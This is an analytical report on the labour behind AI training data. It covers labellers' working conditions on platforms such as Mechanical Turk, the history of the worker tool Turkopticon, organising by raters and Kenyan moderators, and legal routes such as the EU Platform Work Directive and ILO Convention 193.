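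Gonzalo's account is only one person's, but the instruction documents contain similar cases. One task required workers not to count as racist an image that Miceli and Posada considered plainly antisemitic. Another required workers to sort faces into racial groups that made sense in the United States but not to many of the Latin American workers. Some mismatches had nothing to do with prejudice. Yolima, who labelled pictures of homes, kept making mistakes with bathrooms because the platform used a different name for what she called a shower.

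Miceli and Posada call this arrangement a dispositif, Michel Foucault's term for a network of words, actions and objects that together make one way of seeing the world seem normal. In Gonzalo's case it consists of the written definition, the workers' habit of guessing what the client wants, and the fixed list of labels with an accuracy score above it. The list would have little power over someone who could afford to leave, but the Venezuelans in the study earned about $20 a week on the platforms, at a time when they put the national minimum wage at around $1 a month. One of them, Olivia, needed the income to buy insulin.

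The concept improves on Winner's approach by including the worker's need for money, which inspecting the web page would not reveal. It also meets Joerges's objection, because it includes rules and relationships as well as objects. One weakness is that it is broad enough to cover laws, menus, habits and poverty but gives no way to decide which of them to change first. Miceli and Posada also write that the network's goal is to create obedient workers. Their evidence shows that workers often obey, but clients and platforms could produce this result just by trying to get consistent data cheaply.

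The Argentine firm, called Alamo in the paper, shows what a different design can change. Its largest client wrote instructions together with Alamo's managers, and workers could ask a team leader questions. Alamo paid a regular salary, which was only the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour in 2019, but workers did not lose the pay for a task over one wrong label. On one project, the client even let workers invent the labels for vehicles in a video. The client still decided what counted as a mistake, however. Managers told workers to think about what the client might want, and most workers said they would follow the client's opinion when unsure.

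### Consistency and low cost

Clients and managers reply that usable data requires uniform instructions. Eva, who managed an outsourcing firm in Bulgaria, told Miceli and Posada that errors usually come from different interpretations rather than laziness, so everyone has to understand the images the same way. If half the workers label a police car "police car" and the other half label it "car", a driving system is trained on contradictory labels for identical images. Another Venezuelan worker, Cecilia, recalled her trainers using this example to explain why she had to think like a machine.

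For many tasks this is a good answer. A client who needs a separate category for police cars is entitled to define one, much as someone who orders a table can specify its height. In Winner's terms, a shared standard is close to a real requirement of the technology. It would remain one if the workers owned the platform, as Engels said of discipline in the cotton mill. They could vote on the standard, but they would still have to follow it.

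The answer is weaker when disagreement is useful information. Whether a post is hateful depends partly on who reads it, and a client could record that 60 of 100 readers objected to it. If the client still wanted a single rule for removing posts, it could apply that rule afterwards, without penalising the 60 people for an honest opinion.

The need for consistent labels also doesn't justify preventing workers from pointing out mistakes in the instructions. One client wanted pedestrians labelled in street scenes, but its instructions at first covered only people who were sitting or moving, and it later had to add people lying on benches or on the ground. Such an omission could be dangerous if the data were used to train a self-driving car. Workers looking at thousands of street scenes were well placed to notice it. Only one of the three platforms, Clickrating, gave workers space to comment on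 the output they were judging, which suggests that a platform can allow comments and still collect uniform labels.

A platform can enforce a common standard for answers without a harsh rule about pay. It can discard a label that breaks the standard and still pay for an honest attempt, at least until the worker has had a chance to learn the standard. The argument for refusing payment is that some people would otherwise submit random answers. That justifies penalizing careless workers, but not those who followed an ambiguous instruction.

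The argument that appeals would cost little depends on the amounts. Suppose requesters buy 100,000 tasks at ten cents each, for $10,000, and reject 600 of them, which is the 0.6% rate that Hara and colleagues found. If a neutral reviewer costs $1 per case and one rejected worker in ten appeals, the appeals cost $60, or 0.6% of the wage bill. If everyone appeals, they cost $600, or 6%. Free appeals would attract some hopeless cases, so the true cost might be nearer the higher figure, though a small deposit refunded to workers who win would discourage them. An extra 6% would matter to a client with thin margins, but saving 0.6% is a poor reason to have no appeals at all.

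One-way ratings are harder to defend on grounds of cost. Amazon already had the data to score requesters, and publishing the scores would have taken little extra work. Doing so might have driven away requesters who rejected a lot of work, which would have cost Amazon some fees but helped workers and fair-minded requesters.

Low prices may also be a false economy for the client. Clients who had used both platforms and outsourcing firms told Miceli and Posada that platforms were cheaper but firms produced better data. They credited the firms' stable teams and direct contact with managers, which let clients answer questions and correct instructions during a project. The cheapest platform may still be best for roughly sorting product photographs, but a client who needs reliable judgements about hate speech may spend the savings on fixing the labels.

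## Tools built for workers and the limits of design

Irani and Silberman created Turkopticon, a browser add-on that lets Mechanical Turk workers rate requesters. Its history is a good test of how much power a design can shift, because many workers adopted it but Amazon did not change the rules they complained about.

### From a survey to a browser add-on

*Stories We Tell About Labor* (Irani and Silberman, 2016) reports that the 67 workers who answered the 2008 survey about a "Bill of Rights" often disagreed, but that eight complaints recurred. Workers did not know whether they would be paid. Requesters rejected work arbitrarily and ignored messages, some tasks were fraudulent, and time limits were too short. Pay was slow and often low, and workers bore the cost of requesters' mistakes.

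Irani and Silberman built a prototype that October and released Turkopticon in January 2009. The name refers to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Irani and Silberman hoped requesters would behave better if they knew workers might be watching.

*Operating an Employer Reputation System* (Silberman and Irani, 2016) describes how Turkopticon worked. Workers rated requesters from 1 to 5 on pay, speed of payment, fairness and communication, and could add a comment. A browser add-on then showed each requester's average scores beside their tasks in Amazon's list. Someone about to accept a 50-cent task could see that the requester scored badly for fairness, read the comments to find out why, and choose another task. Workers often posted an early warning about a task and edited it once they knew whether the requester had paid.

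By 2016 Turkopticon had more than 55,000 registered users and 287,000 reviews of 42,000 employers, or about seven reviews per employer. Some 20,000 people visited the site each month, but in an average month only about 1,000 workers posted reviews. They posted 5,000 in total, though most of them posted only one. Estimates of the number of active workers on Mechanical Turk ranged from 7,300 to 50,000, so a large share of them probably read the reviews.

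### What the reviews changed

In 2014 a group of economists ran an experiment on Turkopticon. Silberman and Irani call the experiment ethically fraught but instructive. Requesters with good reputations paid about 40% more per hour than those with neutral or bad ones. They also attracted workers nearly twice as fast as requesters with bad reputations.

A worker who used Turkopticon's reviews to move from a requester paying $5 an hour to one paying 40% more would earn $7 an hour. But the 40% is a difference between requesters, so it doesn't follow that Turkopticon raised pay by that much. If the good requesters post a fixed number of tasks, a worker who uses the reviews to find those tasks takes them from another worker. Workers as a group gain only if bad requesters improve or lose business to better ones.

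Turkopticon's reviews mattered to some requesters. One told Silberman and Irani that a bad reputation made it effectively impossible to attract people who did good work, and others said the prospect of bad reviews influenced their decisions. Yet the median worker in Hara and colleagues' logs earned $1.77 an hour between 2014 and January 2017, when Turkopticon was already in wide use. Pay might have been even lower without the reviews, but they did not raise typical pay to a decent level.

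One reason is that a few requesters dominated the site. Silberman and Irani cite a 2015 study that found 10% of requesters posted 98% of the tasks. Workers who relied on a large requester for steady work could feel trapped when it cut its pay, because finding a better one took unpaid time.

The best example is CrowdFlower, which posted tasks for other businesses and later became Figure Eight. Its co-founder Lukas Biewald helped collect Turkopticon's first reviews. He expected the reviews to reward good requesters and thought CrowdFlower was one. But workers came to know the company for uniformly low pay and gave it more low ratings than any other requester. It still kept posting tasks on Mechanical Turk until late 2013.

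Reviews of this kind would be less useful on the newer AI-training platforms, where contractors do not choose among clients. Workers could still use them to compare platforms, but switching means a new application, new tests and perhaps weeks without pay.

### Disputes, threats and repairs

Turkopticon did not define what a pay rating of 5 meant. In the early years this helped workers discuss what they thought was fair, but by late 2013 one worker was complaining on Reddit about "incompetent users" who gave full marks to a task paying $1 for an hour's work. An average hides this kind of disagreement. If five people rate a task 1 and five rate it 5, it scores 3, the same as a task that all ten rate 3.

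In 2015 Silberman and Irani drafted a form for reporting facts, such as how long a task took and whether the requester approved it. A 30-cent task that takes six minutes pays $3 an hour, regardless of whether anyone considers that rate fair. The form was almost a complete redesign, and they had not yet introduced it when they described it in 2016.

Moderation was harder to fix. Academic requesters sometimes "blocked" workers only to stop them from answering a survey twice, not realising that Amazon might then warn the workers of a possible suspension. In 2012 a reviewer accused one requester, a graduate student, of getting people's accounts suspended. Another worker later posted details identifying the student, who received threatening messages, sometimes dozens a day, until Irani and Silberman removed the details.

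They also heard of workers who threatened bad reviews to get paid for work that both sides knew was poor. Some requesters reviewed themselves, which was possible because Turkopticon could not check whether a reviewer had done the task, or was a worker at all. Amazon could have checked both. An outside tool was independent of Amazon's paying customers, but it had to rely on volunteers and incomplete data.

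Keeping the software running also took a lot of work. In *From Critical Design to Critical Infrastructure* (2014), Irani and Silberman describe unexpectedly losing days to their web host's upgrades and rushing to meet new security rules for Firefox add-ons. They kept the tool simple because they lacked the resources to maintain anything more elaborate.

By 2019 the volunteers were burning out. Irani (2025), in *Turkopticon: From Software to Worker Organizing*, writes that Amazon had in effect left Turkopticon and the workers' forums to look after workers, without asking them, and had done nothing about the causes of the complaints. Turkopticon, a group funded by grants and donations, later did part of Amazon's customer service more explicitly. Its organisers sent Amazon's staff a weekly report on badly rated requesters, and some requesters came to them for help with their own accounts.

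Amazon clearly benefited from this, but that does not prove that Turkopticon delayed a fix. Amazon might have kept the same rules even if nobody had helped the workers, and the workers would then have been worse off.

### Heroes and victims in the press

Between 2009 and 2015, Turkopticon featured in 15 news articles. One was titled "Union 2.0: how a browser plug-in is organizing Amazon's micro-laborers". Others called Mechanical Turk a digital sweatshop. Workers pointed out on the forums that these articles all had the same story, in which one group of clever technologists had created the problem and another would solve it while the workers waited to be rescued.

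Irani and Silberman accept this criticism of their own project and call the story the "design savior complex". It left out the tools that workers had built for themselves. A worker known as Miku ran a copy of Turkopticon for use when the main server was slow, and many workers knew about the copy before Turkopticon's founders discovered it in 2013. Another worker, Tjololo, wrote a program that added Turkopticon's ratings to forum posts about new tasks. Tens of thousands of people used the two largest worker-run forums, where workers taught newcomers, advised requesters on faulty tasks and sometimes coordinated refusals to work.

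The articles may also have done some harm. Kristy Milland, who ran the forum Turker Nation, noticed that reports of people earning $1 or $2 an hour attracted new requesters hoping to pay that little. Nobody counted these requesters, so the size of the effect is unknown. Irani and Silberman add that articles calling the work mindless made low pay seem natural, although nearly 58% of the most active workers had a degree.

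They trace the problem to the high standing of design in the economy. Investors and journalists treat the person who plans a system as the source of its value and the people who keep it going as replaceable. A start-up offered to buy Turkopticon from its two founders. The founders refused because Turkopticon would have been worthless without the workers' reviews, which they did not think were theirs to sell.

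After this they stopped helping journalists who would not interview workers. When a university teacher invited them to speak about fair treatment on an online course, they suggested workers instead, and Rochelle LaPlante, a forum moderator, agreed to speak. These changes gave workers more say in how the public saw them but could not change what Amazon allowed requesters to do.

### From software to organising

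In 2019 Irani obtained a grant to rebuild Turkopticon so that workers could run it. Irani invited all its past contributors to a series of workshops, and forty workers took part. Irani had planned to hire an organiser, but the group decided to spend the money training workers to do the job, because they already knew how to reach people scattered across many countries. Only Mechanical Turk workers could vote on key decisions.

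Handing over the software was more difficult. Two workers began learning to code but found that Turkopticon relied on several layers of technology that take years to master. Irani then tried ready-made publishing and database tools, but they were either unsuitable or too expensive. Eventually, volunteer engineers from the Tech Workers Coalition, a group of technology workers and their allies, maintained the software under the workers' direction.

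Sherry Stanley, who lived on a farm in West Virginia, became the first worker to lead the organisation. Stanley had started on Mechanical Turk with no car, in a region that was losing its coal mines. In the Tech Workers Coalition's *Living in the Hidden Realm of AI* (2021), Stanley and other organisers asked better-paid technology workers for regular donations, since pieceworkers aren't paid for the time they spend organising.

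A 2020 survey showed overwhelming agreement on the issue of mass rejections, in which a requester refuses to pay for a whole batch of work. Stanley had once done about 80 simple tasks for a requester, who rejected all of them. Neither the requester nor Amazon replied.

The organisers' petition asked Amazon to limit the damage to workers' approval ratings when a requester rejected everything, for example by counting only ten rejections a day. It did not ask Amazon to abolish rejections, because the organisers accepted that some workers submit bad work. The table shows how a ten-a-day limit would have affected workers with no earlier rejections who had 80 tasks rejected in one day.

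| Tasks approved before | Rating after 80 rejections | Rating if only ten count |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 86.2% | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 92.6% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.2% | 99.9% |

At the usual cut-off of 95%, the first two workers would have lost access to much of the site under the existing rule but kept it under the proposed one. Requesters could still have refused to pay for the 80 tasks.

A few thousand people signed. Amazon's staff met the organisers and, according to Krista Pawloski, admitted that the rejections they discussed were unfair but said they could not remove them from workers' records. In 2022 a company called AI Insights rejected all 70,000 of its one-cent tasks. Six months later Amazon acknowledged that an error in the company's code had caused the rejections, but refused to compensate anyone for the roughly $700 in unpaid wages. Amazon made no concrete change during the three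 years that workers campaigned.

The organisation did achieve smaller things, setting up a way to get wrongly suspended accounts reinstated and helping workers understand new tax forms. When Amazon locked workers out of their accounts, 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They're Locked Out of Their Work* reported that about 30 of them had contacted Turkopticon, which was raising money to support them.

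In 2024 Turkopticon's organisers decided to work on behalf of data workers on all platforms, because so much of the work had moved away from Mechanical Turk. The decision proved wise when Amazon closed Mechanical Turk in 2026. Turkopticon's reviews were then of almost no practical use, but the organisers could still use their contacts and experience. Irani and Silberman had written in 2014 that the relationships formed around Turkopticon would last, at least for a while, if the technology disappeared.

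### Other ways to build for workers

Researchers and workers created Dynamo in 2014 because the existing forums were poor places to plan a campaign. For *We Are Dynamo*, Salehi, Irani and colleagues (2015) spent a year studying what stopped Mechanical Turk workers from acting together. Discussions tended to lose momentum or turn into quarrels, and some workers feared losing their accounts if they spoke up. Dynamo gave them a protected place to propose and debate campaigns.

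In one of Dynamo's first campaigns, organised by Milland, workers wrote letters to Jeff Bezos describing their lives and skills. The Atlantic and the Financial Times covered it, this time with workers as the organisers. The campaign changed how newspapers described the workers but not Amazon's rules on rejection. Dynamo had also found a way to confirm that a member had a Mechanical Turk account, which Turkopticon wanted to copy, but Amazon had disabled the technique by November 2015. The reason is not public, but a tool that depends on a platform's software can stop working whenever the platform changes that software.

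Workers can also pool their data. Eurofound's *TurkerView* describes a site that collected Mechanical Turk workers' records of wages and approval times so that others could see which tasks were worth doing. *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability* (Hsieh, Rao and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending the idea so that workers can use shared records to check a platform's claims and argue for new laws. One of its examples is FairFare, which gathers drivers' data to calculate a platform's commission.

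Their paper is a plan for a workshop, so it poses questions rather than reporting results. Two of them are who would decide how to use the data and how workers could share enough to be useful without exposing themselves. The second is particularly difficult on small projects, because if only six people worked on one and somebody published its time limits and pay, the company could narrow the source to those six.

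The most ambitious projects took place in Scandinavia, where researchers and trade unions worked together on workplace computer systems in the 1970s and 1980s. They tried to give workers more influence over software, workplace organisation and the law at the same time. In Norway, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard helped the metalworkers' union study the systems employers planned to install. By the mid-1970s, Norwegian unions had negotiated agreements that gave workers a right to information about new systems and representatives to deal with them.

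A later project, UTOPIA, worked with Nordic graphic workers on newspaper software that would keep their skills in use. The project influenced designers around the world, but the software was not a commercial success. The Norwegian agreements probably mattered more to workers, because they applied to whatever system an employer bought. Designing with workers is known as participatory design, and Qin and Cheon observe that it now tends to collect workers' stories but examines the structure of their workplaces less.

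There is much less evidence from worker-owned platforms. Qin and Cheon list platform cooperatives, data cooperatives and a proposal for AI models that crowdworkers would own together. They note that cooperatives face difficulties in the market and that computing researchers have given them little attention.

### Design, bargaining or ownership

People who want to improve crowdwork disagree about where to start. Some believe better design can shift power by itself. Others say that unless workers have bargaining power, better design mostly fixes the platform for its owner's benefit. A third group would change who owns the platform first, because the owner can reverse any other change.

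Qin and Cheon suggest that designers could recombine jobs that platforms have split into small tasks, cut the unpaid time workers spend moving between tasks, and let workers plan their own methods. Designers could also show workers how managers use bonuses and rankings to speed up the work. Beyond the interface, Qin and Cheon suggest working on contract terms and standards for whole supply chains, and experimenting with shared ownership.

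Such a change could help the worker in the earlier example, who made $6 an hour from 50-cent tasks that each took three minutes plus two minutes of searching and waiting. If the platform offered ten tasks at a time and the worker spent two minutes searching and waiting only once per batch, each task would take 3.2 minutes. The hourly wage would rise to $9.38 with no increase in the pay per task.

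The requester can then cut the price, however. At 32 cents a task, the worker would be back at $6 an hour and the requester would keep the whole gain. Workers who accepted $6 before may well accept it again, particularly if they have no better option. This is the strongest reason to doubt that design can do much without bargaining power or a minimum rate. A trial could test this by giving batches to some workers at random and checking a year later whether they still earned more. If requesters had lowered their prices, the design would have made the work more efficient without making workers better off.

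*Cornelius Castoriadis' agonistic theory of the future of work* is more optimistic about tools workers make themselves. Castoriadis, a Greek-French philosopher, argued that managers' plans never cover everything that happens in a factory, so workers form unofficial groups that fill the gaps and win back some control. The article describes the same process in the forums and software of Mechanical Turk. But groups that correct management's mistakes also help the official system survive, as Turkopticon's weekly reports to Amazon did. A group gains power over a company only if it can stop correcting the mistakes and the company would suffer as a result.

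Irani's history supports the second view fairly well, but organised workers also failed when they asked Amazon for a modest change. They had a committee, a petition and public support, but no practical way to stop the work, because other people would have taken the tasks. The Norwegian unions, by contrast, had members in the same workplaces and employers who were used to negotiating with them. Comparing a similar tool on two platforms, only one of which had an agreement with its workers, would help separate the effect of the tool from that of bargaining power.

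Silberman and Irani themselves make a case for worker ownership. A cooperative would need only to cover its costs, so it could put workers' interests first. It could require requesters to pay for honest work and could publish their rejection rates without anyone's permission.

Eliminating the fee would not have transformed pay on its own, however. Amazon charged requesters between 20% and 45% on top of what they paid the worker. Even if a cooperative had charged nothing and requesters had passed on the entire saving, the median wage of $1.77 an hour would have risen to only $2.12 with the lower fee or $2.57 with the higher one. To pay much more, a cooperative would have had to charge requesters more, and some would have taken their tasks to a cheaper site. Large clients can also take their work away from today's data companies, whoever owns them.

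Removing the shareholders does not guarantee that workers are in charge either. Turkopticon never had shareholders, yet Silberman and Irani admit that a small technical group ran it rather like an autocratic government. Workers gained control only ten years later, and they still needed outside engineers.

The case for changing ownership first depends on evidence that nobody has yet collected. Researchers would need to compare pay per hour, rejections and the amount of work each worker gets at cooperatives and at investor-owned platforms that sell similar work to similar clients. They would also have to include cooperatives that closed, because the survivors probably had unusually loyal clients or outside funding.

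## What organising and law have changed

Workers who do not own a platform can bargain with its owner, or ask courts and governments to change the rules it operates under. Organised data workers have won a few clear gains, mostly where they were already employees. New laws could bring more, but few are in force.

### Why data workers are hard to organise

A strike works when the employer cannot quickly replace the strikers. In an office, an organiser can see who is at work, talk to people at lunch and count who has joined. A worker on a closed platform may not know how many people are on the same project or what country they live in.

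Suppose 1,000 people share a pool of tasks and 200 of them stop work. The platform offers the unfinished tasks to the other 800. If those 800 had less work than they wanted, they may finish the project almost on time and earn more than usual, while the strikers lose pay.

A company can also remove an organiser by closing their account, and it may never have to explain why. Non-disclosure agreements like the one Oskarina Fuentes signed make it risky for workers even to name the company.

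Self-employed workers face a legal obstacle too. American labour law protects employees, but not independent contractors, from dismissal for organising, and contractors who agree on a minimum price may break competition law. The European Commission announced in 2022 that it would not enforce EU competition rules against self-employed people who bargain collectively with the platforms they work through. Staff at outsourcing firms don't usually face this obstacle, which helps to explain why much of the organising has started with them.

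### Unions, associations and workers' own research

Most of the raters who judge Google's search results and chatbot answers work for outsourcing firms. The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, admits them even when no employer recognises the union. After the union campaigned, raters' pay rose in 2023 from $10 to $14.50 an hour, which was worth $5,850 a year to someone working 25 hours a week.

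The raise ended when Google left Appen in 2024. No agreement obliged Google to keep the work there or the next supplier to pay the same rate. Raters at GlobalLogic had begun organising before the dismissals of September 2025, and two of them complained to the federal labour board that the company had fired them for speaking up. The union has had more lasting success in gathering evidence, including the survey behind *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*.

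Data workers in Kenya launched the Data Labelers Association in early 2025 to demand fair pay and mental health support, and 339 people joined in its first week. An association can admit people who work for several platforms and have no single employer, but no company has to bargain with it. It appears not to have won a collective agreement.

Nairobi's content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules, had organised earlier. Hellerstein's *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (2023) describes moderators for Meta, TikTok and ChatGPT making demands of the companies. In May 2023, more than 150 moderators voted to form a union.

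Omelo and Nyarianya, in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*, report that a more recent Kenyan court ruling confirmed outsourced workers' right to join unions and to benefit from collective agreements at their workplace. The ruling could help workers whose workplace has such an agreement, but a person labelling images at home for a foreign platform probably gains nothing from it.

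The Data Workers' Inquiry takes its name from a questionnaire of about 100 questions that Marx wrote for French workers in 1880. Milagros Miceli and colleagues launched the modern version in 2024. They pay data workers in countries including Kenya, Venezuela, Brazil and Germany to investigate their own workplaces. The workers choose the questions, interview colleagues and publish the results as essays, films, podcasts or comics. Fuentes and Krystal Kauffman, the Mechanical Turk worker who wrote about the platform's closure, took part.

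Workers can find colleagues whom an outside researcher would miss, and those colleagues may speak more freely to someone who does the same job. But the participants are few and chose to take part, so their accounts are better evidence of how an abuse happens than of how often it happens. The project has also put workers in different countries in touch with one another, though it cannot force a company to pay more.

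### Four legal routes

A law can apply based on where people work, their employment status or which company benefits from their work. That basis determines how much each of the main legal routes can help data workers.

| Route | Position in December 2026 | Does it include online data work? | Does it reach foreign companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | Four of 27 member states met the deadline of 2 December | Yes, including microtasks | Yes, for work done in the EU |
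| International Labour Organization (ILO) Convention 193 | Adopted in June; binds only states that ratify it | Yes, including self-employed work | Yes, if they operate or have workers in a ratifying state |
| Kenyan cases against Meta and its contractors | Meta's liability still in dispute | Yes for moderators in an outsourcing firm's offices; untested for home-based platform workers | Yes, the courts have accepted claims against Meta |
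| American misclassification suits | Claims against Scale and Surge; apparently no ruling on status | Yes | Possibly, for work done in the United States; rarely for workers abroad |

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, gives tagging as an example of the small online tasks it is meant to cover. The resulting laws apply according to where the worker is, so a company based in San Francisco must follow them for its workers in Vienna, but a French company need not for its labellers in Madagascar. The directive applies to platforms that use automated systems to organise work, so it may not cover a conventional outsourcing firm with salaried staff and human supervisors.

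### Employment status

The directive's main change is to presume that people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a European Commission estimate that platforms wrongly classify one in five of their workers as self-employed.

Reversing the burden of proof is particularly important in data work. An Outlier worker could point to time limits, automated task offers and screenshots as signs of control. Scale could reply that the worker chooses when to log in and may work for competitors. Neither set of facts alone settles the question, but the company holds most of the detailed evidence. Under the presumption, the company weakens its own case if it does not produce that evidence.

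Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline to pass laws implementing the EU directive on platform work, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* ("Only four countries complied by the deadline"; Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia met parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline* that unions fear some governments will use the new legislation to weaken existing protection.

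The delay matters because people normally can't use an EU directive to bring a claim against a private company until their own country has passed a law to implement it. A data worker in Berlin still has to rely on existing German employment law. noyb could file its privacy complaints without waiting for a national law because the GDPR applies directly. The Commission can take late governments to court, and the court may fine them. Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers.

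In the United States, workers have to bring their own claims. A former contractor sued Scale in California in December 2024, alleging that the company had misclassified and underpaid its workers. A May 2025 suit made similar allegations against Surge. The US Department of Labor closed its own investigation into Scale's compliance with wage law that month.

California's usual test favours the workers. A company that calls someone a contractor must show that it does not control the person's work, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the person has an independent business of the same kind. Scale would find the second condition difficult to meet because it sells the labelled data that its labellers produce. State law exempts some licensed professionals, including doctors and lawyers, so a different test might apply to Mercor's experts.

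Even a successful suit may not decide whether data workers are employees or contractors. Companies often settle such cases by paying the workers without admitting liability. An arbitration clause can also require each worker to bring a claim in a private hearing, so a ruling for one does not help the others.

ILO Convention 193 leaves employment status to national law but requires governments to classify workers correctly. De Stefano (2026) explains in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that the facts of the work must guide the decision, so a contract that calls someone self-employed is not enough to settle their status. Unlike the EU directive, the convention does not require a presumption of employment.

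### Pay

Employee status usually brings a minimum wage, but how much this adds to a worker's pay depends on which hours count. The worker in the earlier example earned $48.60 for ten hours of tasks, searching and training. If an American court counted all ten hours, the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour would come to $72.50, and the platform would owe another $23.90. If it counted only the 5.4 hours spent on tasks, the minimum would be $39.15 and the platform would owe nothing more.

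The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that stand-by time counts as work if it significantly restricts what else a person can do. Someone who must click within seconds to catch a new batch of tasks therefore has a better claim to have their waiting time counted as work than someone who checks a website twice a day.

Convention 193 gives self-employed people fewer protections than employees. Governments must ensure that platforms pay them in full and on time. Such a law in Colombia would have helped Fuentes with the missing $900. But governments only have to "give consideration" to a minimum wage for workers who are not employees, so a country could consider the idea, reject it and still comply.

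### Automated decisions

Data workers who are not recognised as employees can still benefit from the directive's rules on personal data and algorithmic management, which also cover self-employed people. Simet and Bacciarelli explain that platforms must tell workers how automated systems are used to evaluate them, and that only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Haász adds that platforms may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state.

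Human Rights Watch surveyed platform workers in Texas and found that an algorithm had deactivated nearly a third of them at least once. Nearly half of those deactivated, about one in seven of all workers surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. The error rate in data work may differ.

Regulators and courts have already acted against delivery and ride-hailing companies. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's software had unlawfully reduced access to shifts for couriers who missed work, even because of illness or a strike. Labellers might be able to bring a similar claim against a platform that offered them fewer tasks after a strike, if they could find out why it had done so.

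The directive may also make organising easier, because platforms must give workers a private channel for contacting one another and must consult workers' representatives before changing the software. The channel would let scattered workers find out how many of them had received the same rejection or pay cut, though it would not stop other people from taking a striker's tasks.

Convention 193 is weaker on automated decisions. Workers can ask for a written explanation of a serious decision, and for a review "as appropriate" if a platform withholds money or closes an account. Governments must ensure "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano takes this to mean that a person must examine the facts and be able to reverse the decision. That reading is sensible, but De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations and drafted a convention for the International Trade Union Confederation.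 A government friendlier to platforms could argue that a brief check by an employee is enough.

The Indian worker whose Outlier account closed with three days' pay in it would have a strong claim to a review under either reading, but only after India ratified the convention and put it into national law. The ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* confirms that only ratifying states are bound. Governments, employers and unions adopted the convention by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, but a delegate's vote does not commit a country to ratify it. In September, unions in Mauritius were still lobbying their labour minister for ratification, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. ILO conventions normally come into force a year after the second ratification, so this one is unlikely to bind anyone before mid-2027.

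### The client at the top of the chain

A worker may win a claim against a subcontractor that cannot pay. The EU directive therefore requires governments to protect people who work through intermediaries as well as those who contract with the platform directly. One method is joint liability, which lets a worker claim the whole debt from either company. If a local agency collapsed owing a worker €900, the platform would have to pay it.

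Convention 193 likewise requires governments to divide responsibilities between platforms and intermediaries. Neither instrument generally makes an AI developer liable just because it bought data from a platform. The developer is a customer of the platform, like someone ordering a meal through Deliveroo, but its orders are large enough to shape the working conditions of thousands of people.

Content moderators in Kenya have sued the company that bought their work as well as the one that employed them. Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama, sued Sama and its customer, Meta, in 2022. More than 180 other moderators sued in 2023 after losing their jobs. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company that did not employ the moderators, but the Court of Appeal rejected this in September 2024 and let the cases proceed. The moderators still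 have to prove that Meta is responsible for the harm they allege.

Thirty former Meta moderators have since brought a further case against Meta and Sama's Kenyan company, Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. They claim 120 million shillings each, though a court may award much less or nothing. In November 2026 a Kenyan human rights group, The Oversight Lab, called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, says the central question is whether Meta can avoid responsibility for people it never formally employed.

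A ruling against Meta would matter to AI developers that buy labelled data through similar firms, especially those that set targets, supply the software or watch the work closely, because those facts help to show control. A developer that buys a finished dataset has a better defence. This difference could encourage clients to protect themselves by knowing less about working conditions, unless the law also required them to check.

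### Whether employee status costs workers their flexibility

Neither the directive nor the convention requires fixed shifts, although platform companies warn that employee status would impose them on workers who now choose their own hours. The ILO points out that the convention permits self-employment, and an employer can let staff set their own hours.

The companies are right, though, that paying for waiting time changes their incentives. Suppose 100 people are logged in to a platform and each waits for 20 minutes of every hour. If the platform doesn't pay for waiting, it loses nothing by admitting another 50. If it had to pay $15 an hour for that time, the first 100 people's waiting would cost it $500 an hour, and it would start limiting who could log in. Some people would get steadier work and others would lose access.

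In late 2023, New York City introduced a minimum pay rate for food delivery couriers that took waiting time into account. Hourly pay before tips rose by more than half within months, and the number of deliveries did not collapse. But the apps restricted when couriers could log in and made tipping less prominent. In data work, similar limits could hurt a parent who labels images during a child's naps, while someone who already sits at the computer all day would probably gain.

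### Whether the work would move

Evidence from delivery is less helpful on relocation, because meals have to be delivered locally, while a client can move a labelling project to Manila within days. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that a Glovo courier was an employee, and the authorities are seeking about €450 million from the company in contributions and fines. Deliveroo left Spain in 2021, shortly after the government made delivery couriers employees by law, but it had a small share of the market and might have left anyway. Other companies still deliver meals in Madrid.

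Suppose an hour of labelling costs a client €12 in Slovakia and €6 in a country outside the EU, and employee status raises the Slovak cost to €15. A client who cares only about price already had a reason to leave at €12. The new rule changes the decision only for clients who think an hour of Slovak work is worth between €6 and €9 more than the alternative. Jobs that need local language or qualifications are less likely to move than the average labelling job. Nobody has measured how many data jobs fall into the €6 to €9 range.

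The danger is greater between countries with similar wages and skills. By 2025, while the Kenyan cases were under way, Meta's moderation work had moved from Kenya to Ghana, where moderators soon prepared claims of their own. In April 2026, Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that Sama had failed to persuade its client to keep the work in Nairobi. Neither event proves that the lawsuits drove the work away, but workers considering a claim can see what happened to other people's jobs.

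*Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) argues that the Kenyan government effectively took Meta's side in a separate case, about posts during the war in Tigray, because it wanted outsourcing jobs. A country that depends on foreign clients has a reason to keep its labour law weak even if its workers would benefit from stronger protections.

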